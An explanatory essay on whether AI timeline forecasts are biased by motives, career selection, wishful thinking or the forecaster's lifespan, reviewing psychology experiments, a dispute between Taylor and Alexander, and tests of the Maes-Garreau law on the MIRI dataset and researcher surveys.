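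The joining rates are invented and could easily be reversed. People who expect powerful AI soon may refuse to help build it because it frightens them, while people who think it is a century away can take a well-paid job with a clear conscience. Bengio worked contentedly on making AI more capable when he thought human-level AI was distant. If 10% of early believers and 40% of everyone else joined AI companies, only 10% of company staff would hold the early view, compared with 39% of outsiders. One founder of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate labour, expects AGI to take 30 to 40 years, so people don't need to expect AGI soon to start an AI company.

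Employers can also select for certain opinions. Some former Epoch AI staff helped found Mechanize, which angered people who thought a forecasting group shouldn't train the founders of companies that speed AI up. One critic of that reaction pointed out that if a group hired only people who would never start such a company, its staff might all think AI was near and dangerous. Its forecasts would then reflect the opinions it had hired for. Others replied that the group could look for people who expect AI to arrive late but still take the danger seriously.

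Selection also does not explain why the 300 expected AI soon. Some may have understood the technology better than their colleagues. But a teenager who longs for AI to cure ageing might come to believe in an early date because of that hope, then choose a career based on the belief. In that case, selection would explain the entire gap between companies and universities, even though wishful thinking had produced the belief.

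### Alexander's dispute with Taylor

Alexander was among the first to object to Taylor's essay, beginning with the word "scam". He thought she would be offended if he called her a liar who was trying to scam her readers, then explained that he only meant she probably had some bias like everyone else. Taylor answered that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying when he ran his huge investment fraud, but that the fraud worked the same way whether he was or not.

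Alexander agreed that businesspeople were probably too optimistic about timing, for roughly the reasons Taylor gave. But most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of the people she criticised were professors. Unless they had taken their dates from industry, bias in industry was no reason to doubt their predictions. Another participant thought nonprofits and universities had even stronger incentives than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because they advise people on what to do about it. That might explain why they sound alarmed, but it explains early dates less well, since they would also have plenty of advice to give about a danger thirty years away.

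Alexander mainly objected that Taylor had looked for bias on only one side. Suppose someone called the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertisements bias people towards it. Readers would learn very little unless the writer also asked whether the same things bias people towards the Republicans. Alexander thought Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines. If so, her essay should not change readers' minds, because they would have seen such evidence whether or not her claim was true.

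Taylor accepted that researchers feel some pressure towards mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines. But she didn't think she could have written an equally compelling essay on that side without lying. She compared her essay to a court case, where judges listen even though a lawyer could argue for anything, because some cases turn out to be stronger than others. She could not prove that no equally strong opposite case existed.

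Taylor is right that a one-sided argument can be useful, but judging the overall bias requires considering the other side too. In the same discussion, her readers described several pressures towards later dates, including the AI winters and the comfort of not having to think about what AGI would do. They didn't show that these pressures were as strong as the ones Taylor described, but they made it hard to conclude from her essay alone that the overall bias was towards early dates. Alexander suggested testing this by surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. If many more of them were nervous about giving an early date than a late one, that would be strong evidence against Taylor's account.

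In 2025 a participant in the same discussion returned and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. The participant wrote that AI's promoters, whatever their incentives, had been "straightforwardly directionally correct in 2019" that people underrated the technology. But the participant also allowed that "AGI" might have been the wrong word for what was coming, and complained of bad arguments that machines could already do what people do. The admission still hurts Taylor's case, because she relied on her judgement that the technical arguments for near AGI were weak. Readers who used her essay as a reason to ignore those arguments would have ended up further from the truth.

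### Motives that fit any answer

People can often use motives to explain opposite predictions. In a discussion of why AI risk experts were more worried than superforecasters (people with documented records of accurate forecasting), one commenter suggested that the experts' jobs and status depended on the risk being high. Another replied that AI developers' profits and status depend on the risk seeming low, so the same reasoning could explain the opposite result. That reasoning would apply equally to experts on nuclear war or climate change. Alexander notes that critics accuse AI forecasters both of predicting AGI too late for anyone to check and of predicting it early enough that they will live forever.

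The dispute about Open Philanthropy shows how a theory about motives can end up explaining little. Yudkowsky suggested that pressure to please the foundation helped explain why superforecasters it paid had badly underestimated AI. A commenter replied that the superforecasters had been much more sceptical than the foundation. In 2022 superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training runs would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, whereas Cotra's report had predicted $1 billion runs in 2025. Forecasters who wanted to please the foundation should have given higher numbers.

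Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy might have wanted people to disagree with it, but only by predicting later dates. He cited as evidence an essay contest in which, he said, the foundation gave all the prize money to critics who argued for later dates or lower risk. The commenter pointed out that someone could just as plausibly claim that the foundation wanted superforecasters to be more extreme than itself, so that its own views would look moderate. If agreeing and disagreeing with the foundation both count as flattering it, no forecast could show that the forecasters were honest. Yudkowsky conceded that he should move somewhat towards thinking that the superforecasters were honestly wrong. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who had also commissioned forecasts with the foundation's money, reported that some very good AI-focused forecasters he consulted as a check had been surprised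 by progress too.

But an explanation based on motives may be true even if someone can argue the opposite, and opposite pressures don't necessarily cancel out. If one motive moves a researcher's date four years earlier and another moves it one year later, the forecast is still three years earlier than it would be without them. The objection refutes people who infer bias from a motive alone, but it is much weaker against someone who says in advance whose dates should move, in which direction and in front of which audience.

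The selection view has to pass the same test. Its supporters can explain early dates at AI companies by saying that enthusiasts join, and late dates by saying that frightened people stay away, so they need evidence of what people believed before they decided whether to join.

### Observations that would separate the two views

If caution pushes dates later, three patterns should appear that selection alone would not produce. Researchers would give earlier dates in private than in public. Those who stopped depending on grants or colleagues' approval would move their dates earlier by more than people who heard the same news but still depended on these things. Researchers whose life's work might look harmful would also be slower than equally informed outsiders to revise their dates after a surprise like ChatGPT.

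If selection explains the gap, people who join AI companies should already predict early dates before they join and still predict them after they leave. Pressure towards caution gives no reason to expect people who predict early dates to concentrate in AI companies.

The two views also imply different results for a representative survey of researchers. Selection moves people between employers without changing how many of them expect AI soon, so the survey should show no bias from their stakes, even if its dates turn out to be wrong for other reasons. Widespread pressure to sound cautious would make the survey's dates too late, at least if respondents doubted that their answers were anonymous or had come to believe their own cautious statements. A record of forecasts that were too late would not prove that this pressure exists, though, because the superforecasters also underestimated AI, and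 most of them had no career in the field to protect.

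## Does wanting an outcome change the probability people give it?

People who accuse AI forecasters of bias, whether towards dates that are too early or too late, usually assume that wanting an outcome makes people think it is more likely. Psychologists have studied this since the 1930s, mostly with card games and sport. People lean towards the outcome they want when asked for a yes-or-no prediction, but the lean is usually much smaller, and often disappears, when they have to state a probability.

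### Why supporters expect to win

In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted a win for Hoover. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) cites this as one of the first records of a link between wanting an outcome and expecting it, which researchers have since found in many settings, including among professional investment managers. In later presidential races, the correlation between how people meant to vote and who they thought would win ranged from 0.42 to 0.68.

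None of this proves that hope changed anyone's belief. A voter who hears that a candidate handled a crisis well may both like the candidate more and think they are more likely to win. Some voters support a candidate because they expect them to win. Similarly, someone who thinks AI research is going well may expect AI both to arrive early and to be safe.

Wanting something can also make it more likely. A runner who wants to win a race trains harder, so it is reasonable for her to give herself a higher chance of winning. Krizan and Windschitl therefore left out studies in which people could influence the result. Many of the people who most want AGI are trying to build it, which makes their forecasts harder to judge. One engineer can hardly change the date, but the head of a company that spends billions on AI might bring it forward, so part of that person's optimism could be justified.

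Experimenters avoid these problems by choosing an outcome that nobody can influence and deciding at random who will gain from it.

### Marked cards

Rose Marks ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 1951. She showed children pairs of card packs and told them what share of each pack had pictures. A picture card earned a point if it came from one pack and lost a point if it came from the other. Before each draw, she asked the children whether they really expected a picture. When only 10% of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected one if it would earn them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Francis Irwin repeated the experiment with university students in 1953 and found a much smaller gap. The students expected a marked card 61% of the time when it would win points and 48% of the time when it would lose them.

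The psychologist Julian Rotter objected that participants had no reason to separate their expectations from their wishes, so they might have said what they wanted. Later researchers told participants to be accurate or paid them for accuracy, and the gap remained. Krizan and Windschitl combined the experiments in a meta-analysis, which gives larger studies more weight.

| Question and setting | Groups | People | Average effect of wanting the outcome (95% interval) |
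|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no predictions in games of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high (1.89 to 2.71) |
| Probability or confidence in games of chance | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations higher (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Probability in contests and similar events | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations higher (0.08 to 0.31) |

Odds 2.26 times as high mean that if half the participants predict a marked card when it would cost them money, about 69% predict it when it would earn them money. This difference is large, but the same sort of reward had no average effect on stated probabilities.

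One reason is that the probability in card games is too easy to work out. Someone who knows that half the cards are marked can answer "50%", whatever they hope for. But if they are asked whether a marked card will be drawn, neither yes nor no is a better answer, so they may predict the outcome they want. The bias was largest for packs in which half the cards were marked, though the differences between packs were not statistically significant. Windschitl and colleagues (2010) developed this into a theory that people lean towards predicting what they want when they feel they are guessing.

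*People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, by Park, Windschitl and colleagues, tested whether the difference remains when people aren't told the odds. The researchers showed 269 students the end of a close college basketball game and assigned each student a team by coin flip. Students whose team won would get a chocolate bar or other sweet. The researchers stopped the video with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind. They asked some students which team would win and the others which team was more likely to win.

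The two questions are logically the same, but 75.4% of the first group named their own team, compared with 48.9% of the second. Most of the difference came from students assigned to the white team. Among them, 74.1% of those asked which team would win chose white, compared with 31.1% of those asked which team was more likely to win. Park and colleagues found the same pattern with an endurance race. They think people hear "which will win?" as an invitation to give a hunch, and in a separate study people did interpret it slightly more that way.

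Experts can give inconsistent answers too. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study of oil and gas specialists, many of whom predicted that an exploration well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30%. The study did not randomly assign the specialists a reason to want success, so the inconsistency may have causes other than desire. Even so, an expert's yes-or-no prediction can be a poor guide to the probability that expert would give.

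### How small is the effect on probabilities?

Contests resemble AI forecasting more than card games do, because people have to work out the odds for themselves. The meta-analysis found only a small average effect in contests, and results varied between experiments. In a darts game, people randomly assigned to two teams differed by 3 to 10 percentage points in their estimates of each team's chance of winning. In another experiment, a $15 prize affected people's estimates only after they had seen the first round and had something to interpret. In a quiz, people were too optimistic about how their teammate would do on easy subjects and too pessimistic about hard ones, so there was no overall bias. The average leaves out two experiments that found no effect, because their reports lacked the necessary figures, so the true effect may be even smaller.

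Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), the best-known sceptics, ran seven experiments for *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*. In the first four, people looked at a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours at random. They did not give a colour a higher probability when it would earn them money. Krizan and Windschitl calculated that in two of these experiments, people gave such a colour a lower probability, by about half a standard deviation.

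Bar-Hillel and Budescu then used short stories about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody or firms bidding for a contract. Making one side more appealing did not raise people's estimates of its chance of winning, but promising them a ticket for a $75 lottery if that side won raised their estimates slightly. In the last experiment, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Those who would win a prize if it did gave no higher probabilities than those who would win if it didn't. However, the researchers also offered money for accuracy, which may have hidden an effect.

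From this, Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire influences which evidence comes to mind, but not the probability people draw from a fixed set of evidence. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (2019) describes a related experiment in which people could collect evidence for as long as they liked. They stopped sooner when the evidence favoured the conclusion they wanted. A forecaster could do the same, without misjudging any single fact, by reading a few reports that suggest the hoped-for date and then stopping.

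In *Predicting World Cup Results* (2008), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar promised people money if a randomly chosen team won a match at football's World Cup. Those people gave the team a better chance than did people who would be paid if its opponent won. The researchers found a bias of about the same size when they merely described a team as being "of special interest", with no money involved. Attention to the team may therefore have been enough to produce the bias without wishful thinking.

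Attention could explain much of the apparent wishful thinking about AI. People who work on AI spend much of their time thinking about how it might succeed, and that alone could make success seem closer. If so, researchers who dread AGI should give early dates as often as those who want it, and both groups should give earlier dates than equally well-informed people who rarely think about it.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, made a similar prediction for a different reason. He argued that people with something at stake become excited or anxious and mistake this feeling for a sign that the event is likely. They should therefore overestimate the probability of both good and bad outcomes, compared with outcomes they don't care about. He reported support for this in four studies, one of them with football fans. However, according to FORRT's entry for this paper in a database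 of replications, de Molière and Harris failed to reproduce the effect in 2016, and their meta-analysis favoured no effect. Vosgerau's theory is therefore a weak reason to expect strong feelings about AI to make people predict earlier dates.

### Football fans who never learn

Critics of these experiments can fairly say that a few dollars or a chocolate bar doesn't make people want an outcome very much. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) studied people whose wishes were already strong. They asked 386 American football fans to predict the winner and winning margin of each game over a 17-week season. Fans could earn small sums for accuracy and see their results every week.

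On average, the fans' favourite teams won exactly half their games, but fans predicted a win for their own team at least 60% of the time in every week of the season. They were 19 percentage points more likely to predict that a team would win if it was their favourite, and still 16 points more likely after the researchers allowed for the strength of the teams and how well the fans knew them. Fans' predictions about their own team came to match its wins and losses more closely as the season went on, but their bias was about as large after four months as after four weeks.

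The bias was largest when the result was most uncertain. If bookmakers' figures implied that a team had an even chance, its fans predicted a win about 70% of the time. These were yes-or-no predictions, which exaggerate the effect of desire, so the 70% figure does not mean that each fan put the chance at 70%. Massey and colleagues also found bias in the margins fans predicted. Those are more informative for AI timelines, because a fan who predicts a margin has to choose a number, much as a forecaster chooses a year.

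The main weakness is that the study did not assign fans to teams at random. The researchers partly made up for this by asking half the fans each week how much they wanted their team to win. When fans cared more than usual, they were more likely to predict a win. This is harder to explain by loyalty or knowledge, which change little from week to week, but fans might have cared more because their team's chances had improved.

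At least some wishful predictions are sincere and not just shows of loyalty. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for picking the winner of a single game. Of those asked about their own team's game, 81% picked their team for $5 and 76% for $50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also looked separately at 313 people who seemed to believe their answers because they said they were extremely motivated to be accurate, gave their chosen team more than a 50% chance, would be more surprised if it lost, and said they genuinely expected it to win. Even in this group, the odds of picking the weaker team were almost four times as high among its supporters as among neutral fans.

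### Threats and unwelcome news

In these studies, people mostly had something to gain. Many AI forecasters are more worried about what they could lose. Jan Engelmann and colleagues studied fear in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, published in 2024. Participants identified patterns on a screen, some of which meant they might get an electric shock. Their answers could not prevent the shock, and the researchers paid them for being right. They were still worse at recognising the patterns linked to a shock. They were also worse at recognising patterns linked to a loss of money, but not those linked to a gain.

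The effect was stronger when the patterns were harder to make out. Higher pay for accuracy helped only when people could see the pattern better by trying harder. This is better evidence than the football studies that a motive can distort belief, because the experimenters chose which patterns were threatening. But participants were judging something already on the screen. Predicting when machines will match human ability involves many more steps, and the experiment can't show which of them fear would affect.

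Fear of an outcome might also raise the probability people give it. De Moliere, in *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*, found evidence that people adjust their estimates of bad outcomes according to the consequences of being wrong. If underestimating a flood means losing a house and overestimating it means wasting a few sandbags, it makes sense to err on the high side. Bracing for disappointment can have the same effect. Krizan and Windschitl describe nine ways that desire might affect a forecast, five of which could make people more pessimistic.

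People who dread AGI could therefore give late dates or early ones. Engelmann's participants could do nothing about the shock, so an alarming belief would only have made the wait worse. Someone who feels helpless about AGI likewise has more reason to dismiss an early date, while an AI safety researcher who thinks there is still time to prevent a disaster has more reason to take it seriously. Nobody has tested this on AI forecasters, but it would explain why dread seems to make some people's dates earlier and other people's later.

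Desire may also affect how people respond to news. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own chances of misfortunes such as cancer or burglary, told them how common each one was, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the figure was lower than their guess than when it was higher. If forecasters react the same way, those who hope for AGI would move their dates earlier after a breakthrough by more than they would move them later after a failure, so their dates would drift earlier even if the news were evenly mixed.

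Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this result came from the method. Suppose a man thinks 40% of people get a certain illness, and believes his own odds are half the average because he exercises. He puts his risk at 25%. He then learns that the true average is 30%. By the experiment's rule this is bad news, since 30% is more than his 25%, so he ought to raise his estimate. But the illness is rarer than he thought, and Bayes' rule gives:

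his new odds = 0.30/0.70 × 1/2 = 0.21, or a risk of about 18%

The researchers can count someone who rightly lowers his estimate as having ignored bad news. Shah and colleagues showed with simulations that perfectly rational people could produce the lopsided pattern, and their own five experiments found no good evidence of optimistic updating. The available corrections all have weaknesses, so this does not prove that people treat good and bad news alike, but it does make the 2011 result a poor basis for accusing anyone of bias.

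Researchers can easily make the same mistake with AI forecasters. If a new model does better than its predecessor but worse than a forecaster expected, the forecaster should move their predicted date later, even if newspapers call the model a breakthrough. Researchers can judge the change only if they know what the forecaster had expected.

### How much carries over to AI timelines?

The best reason to expect wishful thinking about AI is that the evidence is unclear. Football fans were most biased about close games, participants facing shocks were most biased about blurry patterns, and the prize in the $15 experiment mattered only once people had something to interpret. AI forecasters can choose among chip trends, test results and historical comparisons, and they have some freedom over what counts as AGI. This leaves a lot of room for bias if desire influences which evidence people think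 of.

The lack of feedback is a less certain reason. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know they will soon learn if they were wrong, which would make forecasts of distant dates especially prone to bias. But rewarding accuracy made little difference in their meta-analysis, and the fans remained biased even though they saw their results every week. If forecasters could get regular feedback on AGI dates, it might help them tell strong evidence from weak without removing their bias.

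One study of experts hints that desire affects their estimates more when they judge the future than when they judge the present. In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, experts rated how desirable and how likely various working arrangements were. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.33 for the present and 0.43 for the future. Wishful thinking could explain the difference, but so could a reasonable belief that employers and workers will bring about the arrangements they like. Almost all the experiments that randomly assigned people an outcome to wish for used students or members of the public, so they don't show how well expertise protects against wishful thinking.

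The wording of the question probably matters as well. People should show more wishful thinking when they answer yes or no to "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" than when they have to give a probability. Asking for the year when AGI reaches a 50% chance falls in between, because the question mentions a probability but may still feel like a request for a prediction. AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave earlier dates when they had to name a year, but the survey did not vary what they hoped for, so this alone is not evidence of wishful thinking.

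Wishful thinking can also influence the beliefs of people who don't share the wish. In two experiments with laboratory financial markets, Seybert and Bloomfield found that people bet more heavily on outcomes they wanted. Other traders took the heavy bets as a sign of good information, so trading made wishful thinking worse. This is another reason not to treat huge investments in AI as independent evidence that transformative AI will arrive soon.

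The darts game allows a rough guess at how many years wishes could shift a forecast. The 2023 survey's dates for HLMI imply that the probability it has arrived rises by about 2 percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047. If people who hope for HLMI and people who dread it differed by the same 3 to 10 points as the two darts teams, their dates would be about 1.5 to 5 years apart. Stronger wishes and vaguer evidence could widen that gap. The gap would be much smaller between two people who both expect AI very soon. If their probabilities rise by 30 points a year, a difference of 3 to 10 points amounts to one to four months.

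## Do predicted dates follow the predictor's lifespan or hopes?

The hope of escaping death is one of the easier motives to test because forecasters' birth years, unlike their wishes, are usually on record. Several people have therefore checked the Maes-Garreau law, which grew out of Pattie Maes's lost chart of uploading predictions, against collections of AI forecasts.

### Two versions of the law

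People use the name for two different claims. The weak version is that most people predict AI within their own lifetime. The strong version is that they predict it just before their lifetime ends, as Rodney Brooks said the people on Maes's chart did. If everyone expects to live to 80, the two versions are:

weak: horizon ≤ 80 − age

strong: horizon ≈ 80 − age

Under the strong version, a thirty-year-old expects AI in 50 years and a sixty-year-old expects it in 20, so the predicted wait shortens by one year for each year of age. The weak version would hold even if every forecaster said "twenty years", as long as none was over sixty.

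We can therefore infer little about motives from the weak version. The strong version is harder to explain without personal bias, because a sixty-year-old has no technical reason to expect AI thirty years sooner than a thirty-year-old does.

### How statements became dates

Most of the tests use the MIRI dataset. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They collected 257, including arguments that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Only 95 gave or implied a date for human-level AI.

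Few of the 95 predictions gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. *AI timeline prediction data* lists his rules. He took the midpoint of a range and the median expert in a survey. If someone predicted only partial AI or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. He also had to decide whether phrases like "within thirty years" described a range or a final date. One entry was his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

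These choices can determine whether a prediction fits the law. Suppose a fifty-year-old says AI will come "within thirty years". If that is read as a final date, AI arrives when the speaker is 80, and the prediction fits the strong version of the law perfectly. If it is read as a range, the midpoint falls when the speaker is 65, and the prediction does not fit. Armstrong released the data without his own estimates and encouraged others to produce theirs.

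According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts later recoded the collection, removing survey summaries, duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, and predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart. It also added some predictions it knew of, for a total of 65. Where it could, it recorded two dates for each prediction: the earliest year by which the statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year at which it implied that AI was still unlikely. For someone who disagreed that AI would exist in 2050, it recorded only the second date.

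The median for the first of these dates was 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method. Two reasonable readings of the same statements can differ by seven years, more than the five-year margin in the main test of the strong version. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* also reports a spreadsheet error in the 2012 paper's comparison of experts with non-experts, but the lifespan test doesn't depend on that comparison.

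### How many dates fall near the predictor's death?

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala estimated the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They concluded that the evidence did not support the Maes-Garreau law.

An earlier count gave an even lower figure. In August 2012, Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* on the online forum LessWrong reported that 6 of 37 predictions, or 16%, fell within the same margin. Kaj Sotala, who did the calculation, assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if already older, and removed repeat predictions by the same person.

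Armstrong and Sotala don't explain why the paper has 18 more predictions, but repeat predictions by the same people probably account for most of them. In the comments on the post, Sotala described a rougher check that used 65 predictions, or 46 counting only each person's earliest. Both totals included people who would obviously be dead by the dates they predicted, but whose ages he didn't have, so he couldn't calculate an exact difference for them. Dropping them would explain how 46 became 37, and dropping a similar number from 65 would leave about 55.

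The difference between 22% and 16% could easily be due to chance. If the predictions are independent, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from about 13% to 34% for the larger sample and 8% to 31% for the smaller one.

Sotala published all 37 differences between the predicted date and the predictor's expected death, which show more than the single percentage does.

| Predicted date of AI | Predictions | Per year of the range |
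|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years before expected death | 6 | – |
| 6 to 20 years before | 9 | 0.60 |
| Within 5 years either way | 6 | 0.55 |
| 6 to 20 years after | 6 | 0.40 |
| 21 to 50 years after | 2 | 0.07 |
| More than 50 years after | 8 | – |

The third row has no more people per year it covers than the row above it, though it would contain almost everyone if the strong version were true. Predicted dates range from 41 years before the predictor's expected death to 184 years after, and the middle half fall between 10 years before and 30 years after.

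The median prediction is 2 years after the predictor's expected death, but this doesn't show that individual predictions fit the law. A median gap near zero means only that about as many people predicted AI before their expected death as after it. If half of a group predicted AI forty years before their death and the other half forty years after, the median would also be near zero, even though none of their predictions would fit the law.

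Moving the target to the predictor's seventieth birthday, as on Maes's chart, raises the matches in Sotala's list only from 6 to 8 (22%).

The weak version fits the predictions better, but fewer than half match it, whereas Kevin Kelly claimed that most would. In Sotala's rougher check, 31 of the 65 predictions (48%) put AI within the predictor's lifetime. Counting only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 (41%) did.

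### How many matches would chance produce?

Armstrong and Sotala treated 22% as too low for the law to be true, but they didn't say how many matches to expect if the law were false. Some predicted dates will fall close to the predictor's death by chance. The median horizon in AI Impacts' version of the dataset is about 30 years, so a fifty-year-old who gives a typical answer will name about the year they turn 80. Armstrong noticed that fifty-year-olds seemed slightly more likely than others to predict AI just within their lifetimes. He called the effect very weak, and the 30-year median could explain it.

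A sixty-year-old with 20 years left is even more likely to match by chance, because over a third of all the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, the range that would count as a match for that person.

An invented example shows how many matches chance can produce. Five forecasters aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 have 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 years left to live. Pairing each forecaster with predictions that AI will arrive in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years gives 25 pairs. In 5 of them (20%), the predicted arrival is the year the forecaster is expected to die, and in 15 (60%) it is no later than that year. Age has no effect on the predictions in this example, yet the weak version holds and the strong version gets about as many matches as in the real data.

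The right comparison is with shuffled versions of the real data. Researchers would randomly reassign the horizons among the forecasters, count the matches, and repeat this thousands of times. Shuffling keeps the same ages and horizons and removes only the connection between them. If the real data contained many more matches than the shuffled data, age would be influencing the forecasts.

A commenter on *AI timeline predictions* asked what share of predictions would fall within the predictor's lifetime if predictions and predictors were paired at random, and whether the real share differed. The reply, "Looks roughly like it", linked to another comment but gave no figure. It also concerned only the weak version of the claim, that predicted dates fall within the predictor's lifetime, so it doesn't establish how many would fall within five years of the predictor's death by chance.

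### What a correlation near zero rules out

AI Impacts tested the connection between age and horizon more directly and found a correlation of −0.017 in its version of the dataset. A correlation of −1 would mean that the horizon falls in a perfectly straight line as age rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. This test has the advantage of not requiring a guess about when the predictors will die. If they all expected to reach 90 instead of 80, every horizon under the strong version would be ten years longer, but older forecasters' horizons would still be shorter by the same amount.

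The result is less decisive than it looks, because a few very late predictions can hide a real tendency. AI Impacts allows that some other effect might be masking the law. Sotala's 37 differences have a standard deviation of about 44 years. Suppose the predictors' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, and that horizons really do fall by a year for every year of age, but with that much scatter around the line. The correlation would then be:

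−15 ÷ √(15² + 44²) = −0.32

With about 60 predictions, a measured correlation of −0.017 is compatible with a true value between about −0.27 and 0.24. That is just enough to reject the strong version, in which each extra decade of age shortens the average forecaster's horizon by ten years. An effect half as large, five years per decade, would give a correlation of about −0.17, so the data can't rule it out.

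Predictions about AI are often skewed by a few very late dates, because people can name a year centuries away but not one in the past. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, posted online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), half the respondents gave a year before 2040 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, yet the mean was 2081. Correlating the rank order of the answers instead of the number of years would reduce the influence of one person who expects AI in several centuries.

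The law could also be true of a minority, such as people who hope to upload their minds. The 12 matches in the larger sample make up only 22% of its predictions, and chance must have produced some of them. The share of the sample that fits the law is therefore probably well below 22%, unless many of these people expected to live far beyond 80.

### What the MIRI dataset could be hiding

The people who most want to escape death may also be the most hopeful about medicine, and so may expect to live well past 80. Someone who expects to reach 100 could name a date twenty years after Sotala's estimate of their death and still be counting on AI to save them. Using 80 as everyone's lifespan also ignores differences in health, sex and wealth. The rule for people over 80 is even odder, because if a healthy 85-year-old predicts AI in three years, Sotala's method treats it as arriving three years after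 that person's death.

The extra publicity that early forecasts get could also weaken the apparent link with age. If journalists only quote people who expect AI within thirty years, young people who expect it in fifty will be missing, and the remaining young and old people will predict similar dates. But publicity could also create a link, because people who expect to live to see AI make a better story than people who don't.

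The predictions may not be independent either. In the forum discussion of *How We're Predicting AI*, one participant who knew the data saw no sign of a consensus and thought forecasters rarely cited one another. Another replied that people can absorb a date from their reading without citing it. If twenty people of different ages borrowed a date from the same famous futurist, their predictions would provide little more evidence than one.

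Age is also confounded with the year of the prediction. A woman born in 1950 might say in 1990 that AI will arrive in 2030, and say the same in 2010. Her horizon would have fallen from 40 years to 20 as she aged 20 years, which is what the strong version requires, but she may only have kept her original estimate. Her horizon would also have fallen by 20 years if she had said 2060 both times, though she would be 110 by then. Repeat predictions by people who don't change their minds can therefore produce the same pattern as a hope of living to see AI.

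Changes in the field can have the opposite effect. According to AI Impacts, the six predictions made before 1980 all had horizons below the median of 30 years. If young researchers made those predictions, the data would make youth look like a cause of short horizons and partly hide any tendency for older people to give short horizons. Before the 1990s, nobody in the dataset gave a horizon longer than fifty years. Armstrong thought this was partly because early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, so he had no date to record.

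The dataset is mostly about human-level AI, which wouldn't necessarily save anyone's life, so failing to find the law there doesn't show that Maes was wrong about uploading. But critics of AI forecasts usually use her observation to discount ordinary AI timelines, and this result makes it a poor reason to do that.

### Age and seniority in surveys of researchers

Surveys avoid several of these problems because everyone answers confidentially and at about the same time, and people who expect AI in a hundred years can say so without having to get a prediction published. Two large surveys of AI researchers have tested whether career stage predicts the date a researcher gives.

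Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* On average, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. They had started their doctorates about nine years earlier on average, so if they began at about 24, a typical respondent was 33 and would turn 80 in 47 years. The average answer therefore closely matches the strong version.

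But the match disappears when junior researchers are compared with senior ones. Researchers with one standard deviation more seniority gave horizons about 10% longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from 15% shorter to 42% longer. If a standard deviation was about eight years, then under the strong version that much extra seniority should shorten a 45-year horizon by about 18%, just outside that interval.

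The survey could detect large differences between groups. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those in North America. The two groups' lifespans don't differ by anything close to 44 years, so other influences on the forecasts must be much stronger than the predictor's expected lifespan.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the exercise with 296 researchers in 2019. This time, those who had finished their first degree longer ago predicted slightly earlier dates, but again the difference could easily have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis may have included too many factors for its sample size, so it could have missed a modest effect. Neither survey had many older people. The median career in the 2016 survey was six years long, and few people that early in their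 careers worry about dying before AI arrives.

The 2019 survey also recontacted people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. Each person had aged by about three years, so someone who always expects AI at the end of their own life should give the same date both times, while someone who always says it is forty years away should give a date about three years later. The group's date moved fourteen years later, from 2062 to 2076. That fits neither rule, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant, so it doesn't refute either of them.

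The strong version does not explain more recent changes as well. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the predicted date for HLMI was thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey, but researchers' life expectancy had not fallen by a similar amount.

### When almost everyone expects to live to see it

If forecasters expect AI within a few years, the weak version is true of nearly all of them. In early 2026, the median AGI date on Metaculus was 2033. Assuming a lifespan of 80 years, the weak version is true of anyone under 73 in 2026 who agrees with that forecast. Even the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 falls within the expected lifetime of everyone who was under 56 in 2026.

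*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, includes one from Elon Musk that digital superintelligence might arrive "this year" or, failing that, "next year for sure". Musk was in his fifties and could expect to live to see it, so his forecast passes the weak test. This is no evidence of wishful thinking, because only someone who expected to die within about a year could have failed the test with the same forecast.

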